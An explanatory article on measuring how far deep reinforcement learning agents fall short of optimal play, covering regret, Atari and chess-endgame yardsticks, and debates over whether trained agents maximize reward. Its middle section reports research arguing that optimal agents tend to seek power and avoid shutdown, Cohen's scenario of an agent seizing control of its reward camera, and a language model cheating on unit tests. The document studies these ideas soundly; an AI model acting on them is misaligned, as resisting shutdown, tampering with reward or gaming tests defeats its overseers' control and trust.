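# How far trained deep reinforcement learning agents fall short of optimal behaviour

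## Optimal behaviour, trained agents and how the distance between them is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game, a board game or a physics simulation, and receives a numerical reward after each action. In deep reinforcement learning (deep RL), a neural network computes the agent's actions, its estimates of future reward, or both. Deep RL produced agents that play Atari video games from the screen image, and it was part of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016.

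Much of reinforcement learning theory concerns the optimal policy, a rule of behaviour that collects at least as much reward, on average, as any other. Some accounts of AI systems, called idealized-optimizer models, predict what a trained agent will do by assuming that it follows an optimal policy for its reward. Whether this assumption is a good one depends on how close real agents come to the optimum. That is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because nobody knows the optimum for most interesting environments.

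### States, rewards and the optimal policy

An agent and its environment interact in a loop. At each step, the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which may be zero or negative. In board games, according to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), the state is the position on the board, an action is a move, the reward is the score of the final position, and the policy is a player's strategy. A policy, usually written π, may name one action for each state or give a probability for every available action.

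One run from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward collected in it is the return. Many algorithms count later rewards for less by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of rewards. The environment or the policy can be random, so two episodes under the same policy may have different returns. We therefore use the expected return, J(π), which is the average over infinitely many episodes. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. V⋆ and Q⋆ are these values under an optimal policy. An environment can have several optimal policies, but they all share the same V⋆ and Q⋆ (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). An agent with Q⋆ could act optimally by choosing the action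 with the highest Q⋆ value in every state.

The suboptimality gap of a trained policy is the expected return it leaves uncollected:

gap(π) = J(π⋆) − J(π)

Regret adds up this shortfall over the whole course of learning. If the agent uses policy πₖ in episode k, then after K episodes

Regret(K) = Σₖ [ J(π⋆) − J(πₖ) ], summed over k = 1, …, K.

An agent that learns slowly but eventually behaves optimally can have a large regret and a gap of zero. Theorists look for algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, because the learner's average reward then approaches that of the optimal policy, as *The Best of Both Worlds* (2022) explains. Many theory papers use "suboptimality gap" for a narrower quantity. In *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), for example, it is V⋆(s) − Q⋆(s, a), the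 expected return lost by taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Below, that quantity is called the single-action gap.

### How the agents learn

The deep Q-network (DQN) learns to estimate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, occasionally takes a random one, and stores its experience in a memory. Training then moves each estimate towards the reward that followed plus the discounted highest estimate for the next state. A frozen older copy of the network provides the next-state estimate so that the target does not shift at every update.

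Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. One network gives the probability of each action and another estimates values. After each batch of play, PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than estimated and lowers the probability of the others, while limiting how much the policy can change in one update.

The strongest board-game agents combine self-play, in which an agent trains by playing copies of itself, with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which looks ahead from the current position by simulating moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known case, AlphaZero. Its network proposes moves and predicts the result, and the search uses both to explore promising lines. Training then adjusts the network to better match the move probabilities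 from the search and the actual outcome of the game.

Deep reinforcement learning does not guarantee optimal behaviour. The proof that Q-learning, the algorithm DQN builds on, reaches the optimal values assumes a table with a separate entry for every state-action pair and infinitely many visits to each pair. When a network replaces the table, an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. Murphy works through a seven-state example in which the parameters grow without bound even though the correct value of every state is zero. Networks can also lose some of their ability to learn from new data during training, which is called plasticity loss.

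### A corridor with ten steps

In an invented example, an agent has two moves at each of ten steps, one right and one wrong. A wrong move ends the episode with a reward of 1. A right move earns nothing and leads to the next step, except at the tenth step, where it earns 10. Ten right moves are optimal, so J(π⋆) = 10.

An agent that always makes the wrong move at the first step, which is to stop, has a return of 1 and a gap of 9. After 1,000 such episodes its regret is 9,000. An agent that flips a coin at every step makes all ten correct moves with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or once in 1,024 episodes on average. Its expected return is 1 + 9/1,024, or about 1.009, which is barely higher than the return from always stopping.

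In 1,000 episodes, the coin-flipper has a 38% chance of never reaching the 10. So two training runs that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices, can diverge early. One agent finds the 10 and may learn to return to it, while the other has received exactly 1 in every episode, so stopping at once looks as good as anything else. If the second agent settles on stopping, this is premature convergence, which means settling on a policy while better ones remain within reach. Without the consolation reward of 1, the corridor would be a (short) hard-exploration game, one in which random play almost never meets a reward.

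The corridor itself is easy, though, and learning is slow only because the exploration is random. A learner that remembered which move had failed at each step, and tried the other one next time, would need at most ten failed episodes, for a regret of at most 90. This is possible because the learner can tell from a failed episode where the mistake was. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) describes the worst case, in which exactly one sequence of actions earns any reward and a learner may have to try almost every sequence. With A actions and T steps, there are Aᵀ sequences. That is 1,024 for two actions and ten steps, and a 31-digit number for two actions and a hundred steps.

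Suppose an agent has found the optimal policy but still takes a random action one time in ten, as a DQN agent might during training. Half of the random actions happen to be right, so it errs on 5% of its moves. It then completes the corridor only 60% of the time and earns 6.4 on average, losing more than a third of the optimal return. A gap measured during training includes this loss from exploration even when the learned values are perfect.

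The discount factor can also change which behaviour is optimal. The final reward arrives nine steps after the first move, so at γ = 0.99 it is worth about 9.1 at the start, and the optimal behaviour stays the same. If γ is below about 0.77, ten right moves are worth less than 1, and an agent that maximizes discounted return should stop immediately. By that measure, stopping leaves no gap. Researchers commonly train an agent on discounted return but report the undiscounted score, and part of the measured shortfall can come from that mismatch.

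### Yardsticks

The best return is obvious in the corridor, but in Go or a full-length Atari game researchers have to use a substitute, and what they can conclude depends heavily on which one they choose.

The cleanest way to measure the gap is to compute the optimal return and subtract the agent's return from it. Dynamic programming (working backwards from the ends of episodes) gives the exact optimum if a program can list every state and what every action does there. Laidlaw and colleagues made such tables for 155 environments without chance events, drawn from 67 Atari games, 55 levels of the Procgen benchmark and 33 small gridworlds. Their episodes last between 10 and 200 steps, in some cases to keep the number of states manageable, so the optimum may apply only to the opening stretch of a game. Without chance events, an agent can also reach the optimum by learning one fixed sequence of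 actions. An agent with a zero gap has behaved optimally in that environment, but this is weak evidence that it would cope with situations off that path.

AlphaZero lost none of its 100 match games against the chess program Stockfish. Matches only rank the players, however, as Ahmad, Sturtevant and Bowling (2021) point out in *Measuring the Solution Strength of Learning Agents in Adversarial Perfect Information Games*. The winner may be good, or the loser may just be worse. They propose judging the agent's moves with an oracle, an exact solver. This requires a solved game, one whose result under perfect play is known. Games can be solved at three strengths. A game is ultra-weakly solved when mathematicians have proved the result from the starting position, even if they don't have a strategy that achieves it, as with Hex on square boards, where the first player wins. It is weakly solved when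 an explicit strategy secures that result from the start, as in checkers, which is a draw. It is strongly solved when the result of every legal position is known, together with a way to achieve it, as in Connect Four. An endgame tablebase does the same for part of chess by listing the exact result and the best moves for every position with few pieces.

Ahmad and colleagues turn these definitions into three measurements: how often the agent reaches the correct result when playing against itself; what share of games ends with that result when the opponent tries every possible reply; and how often, over all positions, the agent predicts the correct value and picks an optimal move. The last two can differ from match strength. For example, a strategy that weakly solves checkers never loses, but it may let an opponent who blunders still draw, and so score lower than it could against weak players.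 Comparing an agent with an oracle identifies such lapses exactly, but doesn't show how often they would matter in real play, since many of the positions checked may rarely arise. No oracle exists for whole games of chess or Go.

Where neither a table nor an oracle is available, the best known score, often a human record, can stand in for the optimum. The optimum is at least as high as any score a person has reached, provided that agent and person played under the same rules. Different time limits can break this condition. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) note that most papers of the time stopped each Atari episode after 30 minutes of play and others after five minutes, while the human records took several hours. In easy games where the agent never dies, the score is roughly proportional to the time allowed, so a 30-minute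 limit gives about six times the score of a five-minute one. Comparing a record with a score from a 30-minute game can exaggerate the gap, since even an optimal policy might not reach the record in that time. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend removing the time limit and stopping an episode only when five minutes pass without reward.

In games against an opponent, researchers can also measure a fixed policy's exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent gains against it than against perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses rock 40% of the time and the other two 30% each has an exploitability of 0.1 points per round, because always playing paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, but only breaks even against perfect play. In Go, nobody can compute the best opponent, so researchers freeze the agent and train another, called a trained best response, to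 beat it. If the new agent wins more than it could against perfect play, the frozen policy has a weakness, and the excess is a lower bound on its exploitability. If the new agent fails, the policy may be sound or the training may have been too short.

The last measure compares an agent's average return with the best episodes it produced itself, during training or afterwards, so it needs no outside reference. If an agent in the corridor once earned 10 and now earns 1 on average, it is failing to repeat a result it has already achieved, and the problem is probably in the learning rather than the exploration. This inference is less reliable in an environment with a lot of chance, because the best episode may have been lucky. The measure also shows no gap for an agent that never reached the end of the corridor, since its best episode and its average are both 1.

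Human records, trained opponents and an agent's own best episodes can all reveal a gap. They cannot show that one has closed.

### The human-normalized score

Atari results usually come on a different scale, one that readers easily mistake for a distance from the optimum. Since raw points differ wildly between games, researchers rescale them with two reference values for each game:

human-normalized score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

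Here "random" is the average score of uniformly random play, and "human" is the average score of a human player whom the original DQN researchers tested. A random agent thus gets 0%, and an agent that matches that player gets 100%. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses these reference scores and labels the human ones "professional", while Toromanoff and colleagues describe the same human baseline as a beginner's.

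The formula does not include the optimal score, so it does not measure how far an agent is from optimal play. A few games have a maximum score, which makes this easy to see. Pong ends when one side has 21 points, Boxing ends in a knockout at 100, and Breakout has two walls of bricks worth 432 points each.

| Game | Random | Human | Highest possible | Highest possible, human-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
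| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 21 | 118% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 100 | about 830% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 864 | about 2,990% |

An agent with a human-normalised score of 100% is close to perfect in Pong but has only 30.5 of 864 possible points in Breakout. The percentage therefore doesn't show how far an agent is from optimal play, and most Atari games have no such maximum score to check against.

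An agent can score well above the human reference and still be far below the world record. Toromanoff and colleagues found registered records for 58 Atari games, with a median of about 4,400% on the human-normalized scale. Rainbow, which combines six improvements to DQN, had a median of 200% in its original publication. When the records replace the human reference, its median is 4.2%, and it beats the record in two games. The earlier caution about time limits applies to this comparison, but playing time is unlikely to explain all of a difference this large.

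If the formula used the lowest and highest possible scores of each game, 100% would mean optimal play. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) describes this option but sets it aside because it does not show how an agent compares with people. It is also hard to apply, because the highest possible score is usually unknown.

### Two meanings of a wrong move

Oracles evaluate single moves, and a move can be called wrong either because it worsens the result or because it only delays a win. In board games, researchers usually score a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, without a discount. A move that turns a won position into a drawn one then has a single-action gap of 1. A move that keeps the win but needs twenty more moves has the same Q⋆ = 1 as a faster winning move, so its gap is zero, and a policy that always wins slowly is optimal.

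With discounting, a slower route to the same reward earns a lower return. In Murphy's illustration, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so a two-step detour lowers the return by 0.02. The same move can therefore be optimal for one agent and a mistake for another, depending on the return on which each trained. AlphaZero trained only on the result of the game, so a slow win is no evidence that it falls short of maximizing its reward. For the same agent in the same positions, a study that counts every move slower than the fastest mate as an error will report a much higher error rate than one that counts only moves that worsen the result. The error rate also depends on which positions are included. If lost positions are included, even a random player's moves there count as perfect, because no move can make the result worse.

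However, delay can sometimes be harmful. Murphy describes a small gridworld in which, without discounting, stepping towards the goal and stepping away from it have the same value in the middle state, because the agent can always turn round later. An agent could therefore walk back and forth for ever, making an optimal move each time, and never collect the reward. A similar problem arises in chess because of the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Too many slow moves in a row can turn a win into a draw, even if each move preserves the win according to a tablebase that ignores the rule.

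## Three views of what the distance means

Suppose a trained agent collects 95% of the optimal return in the game it trained on. One researcher may treat it as a nearly ideal reward maximizer and use the theory of optimal policies to predict its behaviour in other games. Another may reply that training gave the network habits that happen to collect reward in this game, so knowing the optimal policy helps little in predicting what the agent will do in another game. A third may ask which 5% of the return the agent misses, and whether it misses the same part in other games.

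For short, these positions are the optimality view, the reinforcement view and the shortfall view. One researcher's work can support more than one of them. Alex Turner's work supports all three, and part of the disagreement is between positions in his own writings.

### The optimality view

Researchers have long disagreed about whether intelligent agents would seek resources and power whatever their goals. Some think this idea just projects human drives onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to make the question precise by using optimal policies as a model of highly intelligent agents and asking which actions are optimal for most reward functions. The answer helps predict the behaviour of an agent whose reward is unknown.

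An invented example shows how the argument works. An agent at a fork can go left to a dead end, A, or right to a junction from which it can settle in either B or C. One of the three places gives a reward of 3 per step, another gives 2 and the last gives 1, and the agent maximizes its long-run average reward. There are six ways to assign the rewards, and left is optimal only in the two where A gives 3. Swapping the rewards of A and B in either of these makes right optimal, so right is optimal in at least as many of the six assignments as left.

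Turner and colleagues call the full set of such rearrangements the orbit of a reward function. They prove that if one action's set of final destinations contains a copy of another's, and the two sets are suitably separate from the remaining destinations, the action with the larger set is optimal for at least half of every orbit. They are most concerned with shutdown. If the agent can never leave the shutdown state, shutting down leads to only one final destination, while staying active usually leaves many available. They illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the usual rules but replacing the score with arbitrary rewards. A player about to run into a ghost on the left can still reach thousands of final destinations by going another way, so most reward functions favour avoiding the ghost.

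They also define power as the ability to do well under many different rewards:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V⋆(s) − R(s) ]

Here E is the average over reward functions, and R(s) is the reward for already being in state s, which the agent can't influence. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3. Actions that lead to more power are often optimal, but not always. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions. This can happen because power is an average, so a few reward functions with large gains can raise it, while the share of reward functions for which an action is optimal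 doesn't depend on the size of the gains.

All of this assumes that the agent picks the best exit. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, even when they play better than people. They still expect their main conclusions to carry over, because the field works to move learned policies towards optimality. They also say that their theorems do not prove that a superintelligent system would seek power. "Most" here gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, but designers choose rewards on purpose, and their choice may fall in the minority.

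Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, also reason from an idealized agent, but theirs has to learn what its reward depends on. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument by imagining a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's experience so far is consistent with reward following either the number on the box or whatever the camera sees. A capable agent would test both explanations, for instance by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The sheet earns full reward, so the agent now does better by controlling the camera than by improving the world.

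This conclusion assumes that the agent forms and tests hypotheses about where reward comes from, plans over a long period, and has no strong built-in preference for the explanation its designers intended. It also assumes that the agent loses little by experimenting and can take control and keep it. Cohen holds that if these conditions are true, the conclusion follows in practice as well as in theory, so any doubt about it must be doubt about the conditions. He does not extend the argument to mediocre agents, because an agent that cannot prevent its own shutdown would lose reward by misbehaving openly.

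Cohen links such ideal agents to trained ones by asking whether a system could maximize reward far better than any person without trying to. He would even describe a program that simply aims to win at chess as a reward maximizer that is convinced reward comes from winning at chess.

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton hypothesized that maximizing reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities people associate with intelligence, such as perception and language, because a capable learner needs those abilities to collect more reward. If they are right, training towards the optimum can explain a great deal of behaviour. However, the hypothesis gives no bound on how close any particular network comes to the optimum.

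### The reinforcement view

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued against treating trained agents as reward maximizers. He thinks deep reinforcement learning will not, in general, produce reward optimizers, which he defines as agents that reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. A person of this type would rather have the brain's reward for eating pizza than the pizza.

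Turner's reason is what reward does during training. In PPO, the rewards from a batch of play determine which actions become more likely, and after the update they have no further role. Suppose a robot receives reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the parts of the network that recognize rubbish and steer the arm towards it. The robot may later learn that a person delivers the reward by pressing a button, which it could press itself. But training has never strengthened button-pressing, so Turner sees no reason for the robot to start. A clever robot that pursues clean floors would even have a reason not to press the button, because doing so would strengthen button-pressing and weaken its tendency to clean.

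In the ten-step corridor, an agent that has learned to make ten right moves earns 10 and has a suboptimality gap of zero. If someone raises the reward for a wrong move from 1 to 100, the optimal policy is to stop at once. The network's weights have not changed, so the agent still walks to the end and collects 10, and its gap is 90. Only further training that happens to include a wrong move can reduce the gap. An agent with a small gap in training can therefore be far from optimal once the reward changes.

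Turner holds his view despite convergence theorems because real agents do not meet the theorems' conditions. His example is value iteration, which keeps a table of state values and repeatedly updates each entry from its neighbours. A large reward anywhere gradually raises the value of every state that leads to it. If a drug on the other side of the world were extremely rewarding, an agent following the resulting policy would travel there to take it. This happens only because the algorithm covers the whole table. A real-world agent that tried every action would quickly destroy itself.

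Turner disputes the common objection that training must produce agents that pursue reward because it selects agents with high reward. He argues that training selects just as strongly for anything that accompanies reward. For example, if an agent receives reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects to the same degree. He adds that evolution selected people for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the spread of their genes, but most people do not pursue that.

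Turner's earlier theorem is consistent with this. In an interview on the AXRP podcast (2021), he used it to argue that objective maximization is the wrong way to think about producing the properties people want from a powerful AI. Read this way, the theorem is a warning about what an ideal maximizer would do. In the 2022 essay he added that ordinary training does not usually build such a maximizer, and admitted that he had believed otherwise even after a doctorate on reinforcement learning theory.

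Many replies accept his account of the training update but dispute how far it applies. Olli Järviniemi, in a review posted with *Reward is not the optimization target*, agreed that people often treat reward maximization as true by definition when it needs an argument, but still considered "trained models get high reward" a good first approximation. He later withdrew the review and then reinstated it, adding that he finds reward-seeking behaviour very likely and citing the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on unit tests (automatic checks of code). Another commenter pointed out that "optimization target" can mean either what the training algorithm searches for, which is a policy with high reward, or what the resulting policy pursues when it acts, which may be something else. This distinction clears up part of the dispute, but the disagreement about behaviour outside training remains.

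Whether reward is the optimization target also depends on the algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) reports the pseudonymous writer Gwern's view that it is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. One example is AlphaZero, which searches for winning lines during the game. In 2023 Turner added a note to his essay limiting it to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which do not plan with a model of the environment.

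Cohen's reply in the Hear This Idea interview concerns agents that must work out their task as they go. An agent that plays one new video game after another has to observe something, usually the score, to learn what counts as success, and it could then interfere with whatever it observes. This argument is strong for general-purpose agents but weaker for an agent that plays a single Atari game with fixed weights. Training can build the game's aim into that agent's network, so it never needs to consult the score. Researchers have mostly measured the gap from optimal behaviour in agents closer to the single-game kind.

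Cohen also rejects the comparison with evolution. Evolution is slow and learns only from lives people have led, so it has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate such a situation and correct the policy in advance. This reply is weaker for DQN and PPO, which have no such model. According to *Two notions of a goal* (2025), learning and acting are separate once training stops, but happen together in an agent that keeps learning. Such an agent in the altered corridor would eventually find the 100, provided it sometimes made a wrong move.

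In December 2025, Turner said he considered reward optimization more likely than he had in 2022. Language models know the concept of reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen computations that already involve it. He still predicts that standard training alone will not produce reward optimization. In his view, a model that games its tests has found an unintended way to do the task, which is different from pursuing the reward signal itself.

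### The shortfall view

The optimality view and the reinforcement view are of little use for predicting how a mediocre agent will fall short. In the first, its errors are temporary, and in the second, they depend on the details of its training history. Researchers who take the shortfall view look for regularities in the errors and try to build them into the theory.

Turner and colleagues made an early attempt in an appendix to the power-seeking paper. In their example, an agent chooses from a huge number of actions, half of which lead left and half right. On the left, the actions split evenly between two final states. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. An optimal agent therefore has two options on the left and three on the right. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost never find the two actions that lead to the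 third and fourth states, so it effectively has only one option on the right.

If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the left has a power of 2/3 for both agents. The right has a power of 3/4 for the optimal agent and only 1/2 for the learner. A prediction based on the optimal agent would therefore get the learner's direction wrong. Turner and colleagues correct this by replacing the optimal policy in their definition of power with the best policy the agent knows, which requires knowing what the agent has discovered.

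Turner and Tadepalli showed in 2022 that the power-seeking argument does not depend on optimality, only on a property they call retargetability. Roughly, an agent is retargetable if its choices shift when someone rearranges the rewards. In the invented fork, an optimal agent goes right in 67% of cases. An agent that picks the better direction only 95% of the time goes right in 65% of cases, and one that picks it 60% of the time does so in 53%. These agents still tend to go right, but less strongly. The tendency disappears for an agent that always goes left wherever the reward is, because that agent is not retargetable.

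The theory of optimal policies can therefore be useful even for an agent that falls far short of optimal, provided the agent's behaviour would follow the reward if the reward moved. This may be true of an agent that makes scattered mistakes, but it may not be true of one that never explores half of its environment. Turner and Tadepalli applied their criterion to policies learned in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are hard to find.

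In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár studied the goals that agents learn in training. Many goals can fit the same rewards. In an example from Hear This Idea, a star is always at the right-hand edge of the screen during training, so "reach the star" and "go right" earn the same reward. Krakovna and Kramár assume that the agent learns one of the goals that fit its training rewards. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it has the choice. Their premise that training does not single out the intended goal resembles Turner's reinforcement argument, but their prediction is similar to the one for optimal policies.

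Cohen expects mistakes like "go right" to limit an agent's ability. A rational agent that finds the star on the left for the first time would try the more plausible goal, see how much reward it earned and adjust. As he recognizes, this requires the agent to receive reward after deployment. An agent with fixed weights that sees no reward cannot correct itself this way.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that existing theory doesn't explain why the same algorithm can outplay people in one environment and learn nothing in another. Worst-case theory also makes random exploration look hopeless. They want a theory that explains why random exploration often works, predicts which environments are hard, and accounts for the effects of pre-training and reward shaping (adding rewards for intermediate progress). They propose the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps an agent must look ahead before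 random play is enough to identify the best action. They tested it in their 155 environments without chance events. These tests leave out how a network generalizes to unfamiliar states, which is where the reinforcement view expects the optimum to be least useful.

A model of the shortfall also depends on the algorithm, so one that holds for PPO with random exploration may not hold for an agent that plans ahead or starts from a language model. The optimal policy is the same however the agent learns, so defenders of the optimality view can accept every shortfall in today's agents and still call it temporary. Whether that is plausible depends on how the gap changes with more training, larger networks and deeper search.

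### What each view expects

None of these researchers published forecasts for the measurements in the table. The entries are inferred from their arguments, and someone who holds one of the views could reasonably dispute a detail. The views agree in many easy cases. For example, under all three, a DQN agent with random exploration should miss a distant reward. They differ on whether a much stronger agent would miss it too, so a result at a single scale rarely distinguishes between them.

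| Question | Optimality view | Reinforcement view | Shortfall view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do errors vanish with scale? | Yes, they shrink towards zero, because training removes whatever costs reward. | They shrink in situations that training covers. Elsewhere there is no general reason for them to vanish. | They shrink at a rate that depends on the environment and the algorithm, and some types of error persist. |
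| Do agents miss rewards they have never met? | Weak agents do. Advanced agents form hypotheses about unseen rewards and test them. | Yes. A reward that the agent never receives reinforces nothing. | Yes, when their way of exploring is unlikely to reach the reward, and this is predictable in advance. |
| Do they keep what they have found? | Yes, since giving up a known reward lowers the return. | Often, but later updates can overwrite the behaviour. | Not always. How often they lose it depends on the algorithm and is open to measurement. |
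| Do they stay near-optimal off their usual path? | Capable agents do, especially if they can simulate unfamiliar situations. | Not in general. They carry over whatever training strengthened, even where it no longer earns reward. | They get worse, in ways that depend on which goals and actions fitted their training. |
| Do weak optimizers still exploit flawed rewards? | Less than strong ones. The most serious interference requires an advanced agent. | Yes, if they stumble on the flaw during training. No intention to maximize reward is necessary. | Yes, if the flaw is easy to find with their way of exploring. |

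## Does more training and search remove the errors? Chess endgames and Chinese checkers

Solved games are the easiest place to check whether more training and deeper search shrink an agent's mistakes towards zero, because every move can be compared with perfect play. Chess endgames suit this test well because tablebases cover every position with up to seven pieces and AlphaZero-style programs play chess at superhuman strength. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) applies the test to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source reproduction of AlphaZero for chess, trained on computing time donated by volunteers.

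### Twenty million endgame positions

Haque and colleagues took nine endings with three or four pieces, counting the kings, and listed every legal position where the player to move could make a mistake. A mistake was a move that turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. The program chose one move in each position. A move that only delayed a win counted as correct, so the test measures the single-action gap for an agent whose only reward is the result of the game.

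They compared two networks. The weak one had received only 60 updates since starting from random play, and the strong one was the best of its generation in May 2021. Each network played first without search, choosing the move its policy gave the highest probability, and then with 400 simulations of tree search per move. The table gives the number of mistakes.

| Ending | Positions | Weak, alone | Weak, 400 simulations | Strong, alone | Strong, 400 simulations |
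|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn v bare king | 8,596 | 390 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Queen v bare king | 20,743 | 109 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rook v bare king | 24,692 | 69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen v queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen v rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook v rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn v pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |
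| Pawn v queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 46,981 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn v rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 |

Without search, the weak network makes mistakes in 10% of positions across the six four-piece endings, and the strong network in 0.23%. With 400 search simulations, the strong network makes 714 mistakes in 20.6 million positions, or about one in 29,000. More than half of these mistakes are in the pawn-against-pawn ending.

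Two networks are too few to draw a learning curve. The strong one is also larger, with 30 blocks of layers compared with 24 in the other, and learned to predict additional quantities such as the number of moves left in the game. Some of its advantage may come from these differences rather than from longer training.

Haque and colleagues also give separate error rates for won and drawn positions, but some of these conflict with the mistake counts. In pawn against rook, their rate for won positions with 400 simulations would mean thousands of mistakes, but the count for the whole ending is 196.

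### What each doubling of search removes

Haque's thesis *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021), which extends this paper, adds mistake counts for both networks at 800 and 1,600 simulations. It also tests the strong network on a random 1% sample of a five-piece ending, king, queen and rook against king and queen. In 830,716 of the sampled positions, the player to move could make a move that worsened the result. The four-piece columns below show total mistakes across all six endings.

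| Simulations per move | Weak, four pieces | Strong, four pieces | Strong, five-piece sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,061,880 (10.0%) | 47,581 (0.23%) | 1.86% |
| 400 | 171,936 (0.83%) | 714 (0.0035%) | 0.086% |
| 800 | 115,659 (0.56%) | 249 (0.0012%) | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 79,991 (0.39%) | 89 (0.0004%) | 0.028% |

Between 400 and 1,600 simulations, each doubling removes about 65% of the strong network's four-piece mistakes but only about a third of the weak network's. A better network therefore gets more out of each extra simulation. Search cannot fully make up for poor training at these budgets either, since the weak network with 1,600 simulations still makes more mistakes than the strong one with none. (Queen against rook is an exception, where 400 simulations are enough for the weak network to overtake.)

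In the five-piece ending, the first doubling removes 40% of the mistakes and the second 46%. The error rate there is eight times the four-piece rate without search and more than sixty times with 1,600 simulations. Haque chose this ending partly because it contains very long wins, so the extra piece may not explain the whole increase.

If the four-piece trend continued, the strong network would be expected to make fewer than one mistake after five more doublings, at about 51,000 simulations. The five-piece sample would need about ten doublings from the same starting point, or 1.6 million simulations, and the full ending has a hundred times as many positions as the sample. These are rough extrapolations from three points each. They also assume that the remaining mistakes are no harder to remove than the earlier ones, but individual positions suggest that some are much harder.

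### How search repairs a move and how it spoils one

At each simulation, the search goes down the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + C × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value estimate of the positions examined so far after move a, and P(a) is the probability that the policy gives the move. N is the total number of simulations, n(a) is the number used on move a, and C sets the weight on exploration. The second term steers the early simulations towards moves with high P(a). As a move accumulates simulations, this term shrinks and Q dominates, so a long search depends mainly on the value estimates.

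This is why search can correct a bad policy. In one queen-against-queen position, the policy gives a probability of 10.7% to a queen move that only draws and 9.7% to the one that wins. The value estimates, on a scale where 1 is a certain win and 0 a draw, are 0.01 after the drawing move and 0.35 after the winning one. After a few simulations, the winning move stays ahead.

Search can replace a good move with a bad one when the value estimates are wrong. In a pawn-against-pawn position, the policy gives 35.6% to a winning pawn advance and 34.8% to a king move that only draws. But the value estimate is 0.11 after the advance and 0.15 after the king move, and the search picks the king move at 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations. The win is many moves away, after both pawns become queens and White wins the black queen with a series of checks. After about 2,200 simulations, the search reaches positions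 that the network values above 0.99, and the advance's average value jumps. From 2,700 simulations, the program plays the advance.

Other positions need far more simulations. In one pawn-against-rook position, the network alone and every search up to 1,600 simulations choose a king move that throws away the win, and finding the correct move takes about 12,000. In a five-piece position that Haque examined, the network alone finds a winning rook move, and search keeps that move for the first 36 simulations. It then switches to moves that only draw and doesn't return to a winning one until after 80,187 simulations, so in between the program plays worse than it would with almost no search.

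Search also gets little help when the policy and the value estimate are wrong on the same positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) tested a chess network on tactical puzzles. The network's value output gave an average winning chance of 63.0% on puzzles that the policy solved and 21.6% on a group that the policy got wrong.

The network alone and the network with search also make mistakes in different kinds of positions. Haque and colleagues sorted positions by decision depth. For a won position, this is the number of single moves to mate under best play. For a drawn position, it is the longest the player could hold out after a losing move. The network alone makes more mistakes at depths with few positions, even shallow ones. Search with 400 simulations removes the mistakes at shallow depths and leaves only some at greater depths.

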